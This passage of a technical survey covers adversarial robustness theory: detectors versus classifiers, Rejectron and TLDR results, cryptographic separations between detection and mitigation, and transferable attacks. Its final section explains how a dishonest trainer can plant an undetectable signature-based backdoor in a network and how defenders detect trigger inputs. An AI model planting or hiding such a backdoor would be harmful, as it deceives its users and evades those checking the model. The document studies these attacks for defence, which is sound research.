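How much data this takes depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers and each classifier labels one interval positive and everything else negative. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two numbers. But no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one, so d = 2.

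A method that cannot reject inputs cannot give a useful guarantee here. Suppose the correct rule labels the numbers in some interval positive, and every training input is 0.5 with a positive label. A rule whose interval contains 0.5 fits this data equally well whether or not the interval also contains 0.9. If the attacker fills the batch with copies of 0.9, a method that must always answer has an expected error of at least one half in one of these two cases, even if it sees the batch before answering.

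Rejection without the test batch is not enough either. Suppose 1,000 training inputs, all negative, are spread between 0 and 1. The positive interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps they leave. A detector chosen in advance has to accept most of these gaps to avoid rejecting most clean inputs. If the positive interval is in an accepted gap, the attacker can repeat one input from it 1,000 times and make every answer wrong.

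A learner that sees the batch can reject every gap that contains more than 20 test inputs and label everything else negative. It makes at most 20 errors, because all the positive inputs lie in one gap. A clean batch almost never has more than 20 inputs in one gap. The attacker can force the learner to reject at most 47 gaps, because each must contain at least 21 of the 1,000 test inputs.

#### The Rejectron algorithm

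Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension:

1. Look for a classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on at most a share ε* of the batch, stop.
3. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 1.

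Here ε* is an error tolerance, not a radius. Each round rejects more than a share ε* of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε* rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε* of the batch and would reject at most a share ε* of the original clean inputs, where

ε* = √( (2d/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, 100,000 training inputs and as many test inputs give an ε* of about 2.7 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

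The bound on errors holds because the true rule is a candidate for c. It agrees with h on all training inputs, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε* of the accepted test inputs, the algorithm would not have stopped. The bound on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input. Clean test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and a rejection rule built from so few classifiers is very unlikely to accept every training input while rejecting many clean test inputs.

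The total share of rejected inputs can be as high as ε* plus the share the attacker replaced, so an attacker who replaces the whole batch may get all of it rejected.

Ordinary learning without an attacker has an error of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, which is much smaller than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable for some classes. For those classes, halving the errors and rejections takes four times as many training and test inputs.

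#### Why the reduction fails for arbitrary inputs

The detector-to-classifier reduction assumes that if an attacker changes an input with label y, the detector either rejects the changed input or labels it y. Rejectron does not guarantee this. If the attacker replaces a picture of a panda with a real picture of a gibbon, "gibbon" is the correct label, so the separation requirement on the classes no longer applies. The reduction would also have to search every possible input for one that Rejectron accepts, and the input it found could belong to any class.

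#### Results with neural networks

Goldwasser and colleagues tested their approach on handwritten letters, including under an attack that repeats misclassified letters many times. The simplest version of URejectron, which chooses rejections without using training labels, was accurate. It rejected mostly adversarial inputs, or mostly capital letters when the training set had only lower-case ones.

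URejectron did much worse against small perturbations of photographs. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* reports a robust accuracy of 72.1 per cent on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but 14.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best setting on CIFAR-10 rejected nothing, and other settings brought robust accuracy close to zero.

This does not contradict the theorem. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, ε* is below 100 per cent only if the VC dimension is less than about 350, and deep networks have far larger VC dimensions. The proof also assumes that the learner can always find the best-fitting classifier in the class, which training a network does not guarantee.

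### Small perturbations and a test batch

Palumbo and colleagues returned to attackers who can move each test input by at most ε, and combined transduction with Tramèr's classifier-to-detector reduction. They count an error when the learner accepts an input and labels it wrongly, or when it rejects a clean input.

Let x be a clean test input with label y, and let x̂ be the version that arrives. Let q be the point one third of the way from x to x̂. It is within ε/3 of x and within 2ε/3 of x̂. Suppose the learner has a classifier h with two properties:

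- It labels every training input correctly, along with everything within ε/3 of it.
- For each test input, it gives a single label to everything within ε/3 of q.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's 2021 work on transduction covers this case. If some classifier in the class makes no errors at radius 2ε/3, then with probability at least 1 − δ, any such h mislabels at most this share of the points q:

(d log 2n + log(1/δ)) / n

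The learner then applies the classifier-to-detector reduction to h with a search radius of ε/3. The point halfway between q and x̂ is within ε/3 of both, so the proof of Theorem 5 still applies. If h is right at q, the detector either rejects x̂ or labels it y. If the attacker does not change x, then x, q and x̂ are the same point, and the detector accepts it. The detector therefore makes an error on x̂ only if h is wrong at q.

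The transductive result covers the first third of the distance, and rejection covers the other two thirds. This proof would not work with the distance split in half, because Theorem 5 at ε/2 requires a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x, and transduction only ensures that h's label is constant around one point on the attacker's path.

#### The learner may find no suitable classifier

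The learner is given x̂ but not x or q. It searches for a classifier h whose label is constant within ε of x̂, which ensures that the label is also constant within ε/3 of q. Such a classifier is certain to exist if the class contains one that makes no errors at radius 2ε, the same condition that transduction alone needs to handle radius ε. If only the weaker condition at 2ε/3 holds, the search may fail, but any detector the learner returns still satisfies the error bound.

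*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* gives an example in which a learner that combines transduction with rejection succeeds, although transduction alone cannot. The two classes lie at −1 and 1, an attacker can move an input by less than 1.5, and each classifier splits the line at a whole number. Without rejection, no learner can get its error below one half, because the attacker can move both classes to 0. With rejection, the learner makes no errors once both classes appear in the training data. Only the split at 0 fits that data, so the learner doesn't need the test batch, and the example is better evidence for rejection than for transduction.

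The detector-to-classifier reduction fails here because the guarantee covers only the inputs in the batch. If x̂ is submitted, the detector might reject the clean x, since h's label may change near x on the side away from x̂. A search from x̂ might then find no accepted point, or find one that the attacker never submitted and that has the wrong label.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

TLDR, the practical version, trains a network adversarially on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test batch together. Like CPR, it then rejects any image whose predicted label a gradient attack can change, here with a perturbation of at most 2/255.

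The attacker has to submit the batch before the learner trains the final network, so the strongest attack in the tests simulates that training. It trains a network on the current batch, perturbs the images against all the networks trained so far, and repeats this ten times. It is also designed to keep the images far enough from the decision boundary to be accepted.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from the 2024 version of the paper. Figures are percentages.

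| Defence | Images rejected under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 44.8 |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 38.4 | 63.4 |
| Best defence with transduction only | none | 54.1 |
| TLDR, small network | 20.8 | 73.9 |
| TLDR, larger network | 11.1 | 81.6 |
| Best published classifier in the comparison | none | 71.1 |

The first version of the paper, from 2023, had only the small network and compared its 73.9 per cent with a record of 66.6.

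Most of the improvement seems to come from rejection. In the 2023 version, Palumbo and colleagues removed each part of TLDR in turn. Robust accuracy fell only from 73.9 to 72.5 per cent when they left the test images out of training, but to 51.6 per cent when they removed rejection. On MNIST, training on the test images slightly lowered robust accuracy.

The 72.5 per cent is still well above the 63.4 per cent for adversarial training with rejection, although neither defence trains on the test images. One likely reason is that the attacker had to attack stand-ins for TLDR's final network, but could target the adversarially trained network directly. Some of TLDR's advantage may therefore come from training the network after the attack, with random choices the attacker does not know.

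In 2023, Palumbo and colleagues also applied Tramèr's plausibility check, and found that 73.9 per cent was below the 79 per cent that the best classifier in Tramèr's survey reached at 4/255. The later result of 81.6 per cent is above that figure. It could still be correct, because Theorem 4 does not cover a defence that retrains for each batch, and classifiers have improved since 2021. But the result depends mainly on attacks designed by the defence's developers, and a stronger attack could lower it. TLDR also needs large batches, about the size of the training set, to spread the computation of retraining over enough inputs.

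A further experiment tested Theorem 5 without transduction. It used networks trained at 4/255 and turned into detectors, with a gradient attack in place of the exact search. On CIFAR-10, a larger network had a robust accuracy of 60.2 per cent at 4/255, and its detector had 60.1 per cent at 8/255. For the small network, both figures were 56.4 per cent. Under Theorem 5, the two figures should be equal with an exact search, so the fast approximation appears to lose little accuracy, at least against the attack used.

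### Whether the saving in training data survives

Palumbo and colleagues present their theorem as a way to reduce the training data needed. Its error bound is proportional to d/n, whereas the best bound they cite for robust learning without the test batch has 2^d in place of d. The 2^d bound, from 2019, was only an upper limit on the data required, and nobody had shown that robust learning needs that much.

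The exponential saving comes from the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension after classifiers and inputs swap roles. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10. Montasser (2026) points out in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that d* equals d for linear classifiers and is at most a polynomial in d for some neural networks, so the saving is not exponential for all classes.

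Montasser then removed the exponential. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack, a learner without the test batch can reach a robust risk proportional to d/n. The learner draws many random samples from its training data, fits a robust classifier to each, and takes a majority vote. A single robust classifier may be wrong at some perturbation of almost every new input, but classifiers fitted to different samples tend to fail at different perturbations, so most of them are right at any one perturbed input.

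Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same rate with a different vote, in which each classifier trains on a random subset containing, on average, half the data. In the proof, they leave out each training example in turn, test the vote on it, and show that the vote fails under attack on at most 60d of the examples, however large the training set. They also found the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfect. Both rates match those for learning without an attacker, up to constant factors.

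These results hold for any perturbation set. The learned classifier yields a detector with the same risk bound at twice the radius, as long as the distance has halfway points (Theorem 5). The table compares the options when the class contains a classifier that makes no errors at radius 2r. The last two columns show how the known bounds on the amount of training data grow with d.

| Method | Radius covered | Radius if 2r = 8/255 | Data bound before 2026 | Data bound in 2026 |
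|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transduction alone | r | 4/255 | linear | linear |
| Classifier without the test batch | 2r | 8/255 | exponential | linear |
| Transduction and rejection | 3r, if the learner finds a suitable classifier | 12/255 | linear | linear |
| Detector from Theorem 5, without the test batch | 4r | 16/255 | exponential | linear |

Combining transduction with rejection no longer has an advantage in data. A detector that never sees the test batch now covers a larger radius, with an equally good bound and no risk of finding nothing.

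Transduction may still require fewer training runs, because the transductive learner needs a single classifier from the hypothesis class, while a majority vote usually lies outside that class. Montasser proved that, for some hypothesis classes, a learner restricted to calling a robust training program must call it at least d* times, however much data it has.

The 2026 results are also consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues, who found that robustness on two clusters of points takes far more data than clean accuracy. VC bounds describe how many examples a class of classifiers needs on its hardest distribution. For linear classifiers on k input values, the bounds grow in proportion to k, while Schmidt and colleagues' robust learner needs only about √k examples. As Hanneke and Shaeiri note, robustness can require extra data on a particular distribution even if it requires none in the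 worst case.

The 2026 theorems do not affect the advantage that Goldwasser and colleagues get from rejecting inputs. Those theorems compare the learner with a classifier that is robust to every change the attacker can make. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting the attacker can submit any input, and no useful classifier is robust against such an attacker.

### Random directions in feature space

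A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. A small change to the image can move its features a long way. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) models this with an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only within a randomly chosen subspace, such as a line in a random direction. The paper proves that every classifier that has two or more classes and cannot abstain has at least one class for which the attacker can cause misclassification with significant probability.

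For example, suppose we move one input from each of two classes the same large distance in the same random direction. The gap between them is then tiny compared with how far they have moved, so a classifier will usually give both the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

A detector can reject points that are far from all training examples. The attack then succeeds only if the random line passes close to an example of another class. Suppose such an example is at distance D and the detector accepts points within D/10 of it. The probability that a random line passes through that region is about 6 per cent in two dimensions, 0.5 per cent in three, and less than one in a billion in ten. Networks typically use hundreds of features, so this kind of attack rarely works if the classes are well separated.

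The detector-to-classifier reduction fails because the detector withstands one random move but not two moves in directions the attacker chooses. When the detector rejects a point, the classifier is not given the direction of the attack, so it has to search every line through the point. Together these lines cover the whole space, including the accepted regions of every class. If the classifier were given the direction, it could search a single line and would nearly always find the right class.

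In experiments, the paper's algorithm achieved certified robustness in this model on features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related images close together. The certificates depend on the assumption of random directions, so they do not cover an attacker who can steer the features towards a chosen example of another class.

### Predictions made one at a time

Abstention also helps when inputs arrive in sequence and the learner finds out the true label after each answer. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of T inputs in which most come from a fixed distribution and an attacker secretly inserts the rest. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but abstaining counts only if the input came from the distribution. As with Rejectron, the correct label is that of the input received, and the learner's decision depends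 on other inputs, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply. Earlier work showed that a learner who knows the distribution can keep the expected number of errors to about d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. Edelman and Goel proved that a learner who does not know it must make at least about √T errors for some classes, even when d is 1. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14. Their proof uses a stream of about √T blocks, and the learner cannot tell which one came from the distribution. Each abstention therefore has a chance of about 1/√T of being an error, and answering is about as risky until the block's one positive input appears. They also gave a method for straight-line boundaries in the plane whose expected number of errors grows roughly as T^(2/3).

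## Attackers and defenders with limited computation

Robust risk with detection counts every damaging perturbation within the radius, including any that would take centuries of computing to find. Real attackers have limited time, so a detector could have a high robust risk and still be safe in practice. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Tramèr's equivalence does not hold for detectors that are safe only against efficient attackers.

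### A detector that relies on digital signatures

Garg and colleagues (2020) used cryptography to construct a learning task on which unlimited attackers succeed and efficient ones fail. A simple example with digital signatures shows what this does to the detector-to-classifier reduction. Suppose that every clean input has three parts:

- a random serial number of 4,000 bits
- a label, A or B with equal probability, stored as one bit
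- a 512-bit signature on the serial number and the label together

A trusted source makes the signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a public key. The distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ, and ε is 1,026.

The detector outputs the label in the input if the signature is valid, and rejects the input otherwise. To fool it, an attacker needs a validly signed input with the wrong label. Another clean input won't work, because two random serial numbers differ in about 2,000 bits, which is outside the radius. So the attacker would have to forge a signature, which a good signature scheme makes infeasible for efficient attackers.

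The detector is safe against efficient attackers at a radius of 1,026 bits. At half that radius, an attacker can change 513 bits, which is just enough to overwrite the label and the signature with zeros. Only the serial number remains, and it is unrelated to the label, so every classifier, however much computation it uses, is wrong about half the time.

The proof of Theorem 4 fails at the search. After the attacker erases the label and signature, the classifier tries every possible replacement and finds the original input. But it also finds an input with the same serial number, the opposite label and a valid signature. Such a signature must exist, because the source could have signed that label instead. No efficient attacker could find this forgery, but the classifier's unlimited search does. The detector accepts both inputs, so the classifier cannot tell which one is the original.

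An efficient search would not find the forgery, since that would be an efficient attack on the detector. But it would not find the original signature either, so the classifier would still have to guess.

The classifier-to-detector reduction has a similar problem. Suppose an efficient search replaces the exhaustive one, and an attacker moves x to an input x̂ that the classifier mislabels. The classifier may label the point halfway between them correctly, which would give the detector a reason to reject x̂. The attacker knows x and can compute this point immediately, but the defender has only x̂ and may never find it.

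So in principle, a detector could fail Tramèr's plausibility check and still withstand every practical attack. Its developers would need a reason to think that damaging perturbations are hard to find, as the signature scheme provides here. Photographs in the standard datasets carry no signatures, and ordinary search methods broke the detectors that researchers re-evaluated.

### Hard to classify, easy to detect

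The hardness results of Bubeck and colleagues, and later ones by Degwekar and colleagues, rule out only efficient learning of robust classifiers. They do not apply to detectors, because the reduction turns a detector into a slow classifier.

Linear codes give a task where a detector is easy to build and a classifier is hard to build. The clean inputs are random codewords of a randomly chosen linear code, and the label is the first bit of the message each codeword encodes. Given somewhat more examples than the message has bits, a learner can solve linear equations to find the parity checks and the rule for the label. The resulting detector rejects any input that fails a check and labels the rest. It is robust to any number of flipped bits below the code's minimum distance, even against attackers with unlimited computation.

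A classifier robust at half that radius must recover the message bit from a corrupted codeword, and no known efficient algorithm does this for random linear codes with that many errors.

### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, made limited computation part of the definitions. In their game, a trainer draws K labelled examples, publishes a model f and keeps some information private. An attacker studies f and submits any input, with no limit on its distance from a clean one. A defender with the private information then responds in one of two ways:

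- **Defence by detection.** The defender raises an alarm or stays silent. If it stays silent, f's answer must be correct.
- **Defence by mitigation.** The defender raises an alarm or gives its own answer, which must be correct.

All parties must be efficient. The defender may fail only with small probability and must rarely raise an alarm on natural inputs. In Tramèr's terms, mitigation is a detector, and detection is an alarm attached to a fixed classifier.

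For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender answers with f's label unless the detector raises an alarm. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the mitigator's label and raises an alarm if it differs from f's. If f is wrong and the mitigator is right, the labels differ, because each input has only one correct label. On natural inputs both are usually right, so their labels agree and the defender raises no alarm.

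Both conversions are fast and need no bound on the perturbation, which Gluch and Goldwasser contrast with Tramèr's slow reduction. But the two results are not directly comparable. A mitigator may also reject inputs, so the conversion does not produce a classifier that must label every input. The signature example has a good detector but no robust classifier.

### A task that allows mitigation but not detection

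In a generative task, such as writing or translation, an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Each input has a level k and contains a proof that somebody knows k different signatures. A valid answer is a proof that somebody knows at least k + ⌊√k⌋ signatures. Forging signatures is infeasible, so the only way to get more is to draw more examples. Natural inputs have level k with probability 2^(−k), so a model that can answer inputs only up to a moderately high level almost never fails on natural inputs.

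Every answer is also a valid input at a higher level. The attacker starts with a level 1 input and feeds each of the model's answers back as the next input, reaching level 10,000 within about 200 rounds. The model must fail at some point, because it contains only as many signatures as its trainer collected.

The attacker encrypts an input on which the model fails and submits it. Half of all natural inputs are also encrypted, and the encryption lets a model compute an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. The defender therefore can't read the input's level to tell a hard input from an easy one, and can't check whether f's answer is valid.

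A mitigator doesn't need to know an input's level. Suppose the trainer has collected 10,000 signatures and published proofs up to that level. An attacker with fewer signatures can get an input of level 10,000 from the model, but no higher. Answering an input of that level takes 10,100 signatures, so the mitigator draws enough new examples to get another 100 and answers every input with a proof at level 10,100.

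Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the trainer could draw the extra examples before the attack and keep them private. The advantage in this task therefore comes from withholding information that is not in the published model.

### Why many valid answers matter

Converting a mitigation into a detector involves comparing two answers. In classification, if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. But two good translations of a paragraph rarely match word for word, so a detector that rejected an input whenever the answers differed would reject almost everything. Tramèr's classifier-to-detector reduction, which rejects an input if the output changes for a nearby input, would have the same problem with translation.

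The detector-to-classifier reduction also fails when valid requests that are close together need different responses. Suppose a system accepts correctly spelled requests and rejects misspelled ones. A user asks for a recipe with leeks, and an attacker changes one letter to make "beeks". A search of all requests one letter away could find "leeks" or "beets". Either word gives the right label if the task is to classify the request as being about food, but if the task is to write a recipe, a correct response to the beet request is useless to the user who asked for leeks.

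The reduction would still work if, whenever the system accepted a request within two letters of the original, it had to give an answer that was valid for the original. But "beets" and "leeks" differ by two letters, so a system that accepted a real request for beets would then have to answer with a recipe that also suited someone who wanted leeks.

Ball and colleagues (2025) reach a related negative result for filters that try to block harmful prompts before a language model receives them.

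### The 2026 version

In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser, now with Struss, reissued the paper as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Researchers had long known that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. The 2025 version considered the conjecture that any task with an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. The new version asks how much computation the two sides need, and uses three terms:

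- A **transferable attack** produces inputs on which every defender of a limited size often errs, although none of these defenders flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.
- An **adversarial defence** fixes its model and its rule for flagging inputs before the attack. Against each attacker of a limited size, either the model rarely errs or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones.
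- An **active adversarial defence** has to meet the same conditions, but it can compute a new answer after the input arrives.

Size here means the number of elementary operations in a circuit that carries out the whole computation.

An adversarial defence is easier to achieve than the 2025 defence by detection, because it need not flag every wrong answer and may flag any number of natural inputs. Proving that no adversarial defence exists is therefore a stronger result than proving the same of defence by detection, while proving that one exists is a weaker result.

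#### Classification

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that every classification task that a sufficiently small learner can solve has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence. The winning side needs roughly the square of its opponents' size. For example, ignoring constants and logarithms, either an attack using 10^12 operations fools every defender limited to 10^6, or a defence using 10^12 operations withstands every attacker limited to 10^6. The result does not establish which side wins when both have similar resources.

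The proof treats the contest as a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives each side a best random mixture of strategies. A mixture of about √S circuits, each of size about √S, is nearly as good as the best one, and a single circuit of size about S can contain the whole mixture. If the game favours the attackers, their mixture is a transferable attack; otherwise, the defenders' mixture yields an adversarial defence. Half the time, this defence flags inputs on which the mixture's label differs from the published model's, as in the 2025 proof.

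The guarantee for the defence is weak. If the learner errs at most 1 per cent of the time, then at least one of two things exists. The first is an attack that makes every small defender err at least 10 per cent of the time while changing its flag rate by less than one percentage point. The second is a defence with which, against each small attacker, the model errs less than 25 per cent of the time or its flag rate changes by at least 0.005 percentage points. A change that small would hardly help anyone decide which inputs to reject.

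*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch, Turan and colleagues, 2025) has an earlier result that includes a third possibility, a watermark, which is a hidden signal that identifies a model's output. The new result for classification does not need this third possibility.

Public-key encryption gives a simple classification task with a transferable attack. Each natural input contains a plain bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A learner gets every natural input right by reading the plain bit. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another random bit beside it. No efficient defender can tell whether the two bits match, so every efficient defender is wrong about half the time and flags these inputs about as often as natural ones. Adding an encrypted bit that is always 0 on natural inputs and reverses the label when it is 1 makes any two-label task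 vulnerable in the same way.

Other tasks have a defence that works however much computation the attacker has. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the label depends on whether the number reaches an unknown threshold. The defender flags any number whose label the training examples don't determine. The published model can err only on those numbers, and with enough training examples the defender flags few natural inputs.

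#### Generation

The 2026 version proves two separations for generative tasks, each using a task that has an active adversarial defence but no adversarial defence. The first task is a revised form of the 2025 task. The second is new and uses computing steps instead of signatures. Its level-k input contains the state of a long computation after k steps and a proof that the state is correct. A valid answer gives the state at least √k steps later.

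The table leaves out factors that depend only on the length of the input. K is the number of training examples, S is the size of the training computation, and η is a constant between 1/2 and 1.

| | Levels count signatures | Levels count computing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work by the active defence on each input | 4√K new examples | A computation of size S^(1/(2η)) |
| Attackers it withstands | Efficient, with up to K/4 examples | Any fixed multiple of S in size |
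| What an attacker needs to beat every fixed defence | About √K examples | S^(1/(2η)) times the cost of running the published model |
| Assumptions in addition to the encryption scheme | Unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that reveal nothing about the signatures | A computation that parallel processors cannot shorten much, and proofs that can be extended step by step |

Both separations use identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and has a separate key for each named recipient. Natural encrypted inputs come with the key for an unrelated recipient. The attacker collects these keys and uses them to test the model on encrypted inputs and read its answers. This prevents a trainer from avoiding the attack by using a model that does better on encrypted inputs than on plain ones.

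The attacker causes an error rate of about 25 per cent against every fixed defence. It sends a hard encrypted input half the time and a natural unencrypted one the other half, to match the natural mixture. The model fails on at least half of the hard inputs.

In the task with computing steps, the active defence uses no private information and does not consult the published model. An input at level 1,000,000 already contains the result of a million steps, so the defence needs only another thousand steps to answer it. A fixed model has to store its answers in advance, so the attacker can look for a level that those answers do not cover. The defence benefits here from computing after the input arrives, whereas in the task with signatures it benefited from secrecy.

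This task also has no transferable attack when the attacker's size is less than the square of the defender's, because the active defence answers everything such an attacker can produce. A generative task can therefore have neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence at those sizes.

The 2025 separation still holds, with new definitions and slightly different quantities. The attack now takes about √K examples instead of a constant number. The result on transferable attacks and adversarial defences replaces the equivalence between detection and mitigation. Neither version shows that ordinary language models behave this way.

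### Detecting backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can add a signature check to a network, so that slightly changing any input to hide a valid signature in it alters the output. Someone who can only query the network has no efficient way to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

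Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge a particular input when it arrives. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f with two possible labels, from a class of functions that the defender knows.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
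3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give the trigger the opposite label and may disagree with f on at most a share ρ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has a full description of the function it receives and can draw more inputs from the distribution.

The attacker must choose f before the trigger is known. Suppose instead that it could choose f afterwards, and that each function gives label 1 to a single input and 0 to all others. The attacker could then let f give label 1 to the trigger and f* give it to some other random input. Whichever pair the defender received, it would almost always have a function with a randomly placed 1 and an input labelled 0, so it could only guess.

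With unlimited computation, the defender can predict the input's label from the function's values on a small random sample of other inputs. It repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the label the function gives. The samples must be small enough that most of them contain none of the inputs the backdoor changes. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, the defender's error rate is at most about 15dρ, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ρ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. For d = 10 and a backdoor that changes one input in 100,000, that is 0.15 per cent. Up to a constant factor, no defender can do better in general.

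Efficient defenders can protect every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and some that no efficient algorithm can learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, they cannot protect the class of all functions computed by polynomial-size circuits. One of these assumptions is that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from.

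Decision trees, which label an input by applying a series of tests to it, are a natural example of the difference between defending and learning. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues' defence for trees of polynomial size takes only as long as evaluating one tree, which is faster than learning the tree.

This does not make detection easier than classification in Tramèr's sense, because with two labels, a defender who knows that an input's label is wrong also knows the right one. Detection is easier here than learning the whole function from examples, and the defender has the advantage of a complete function that is correct almost everywhere.
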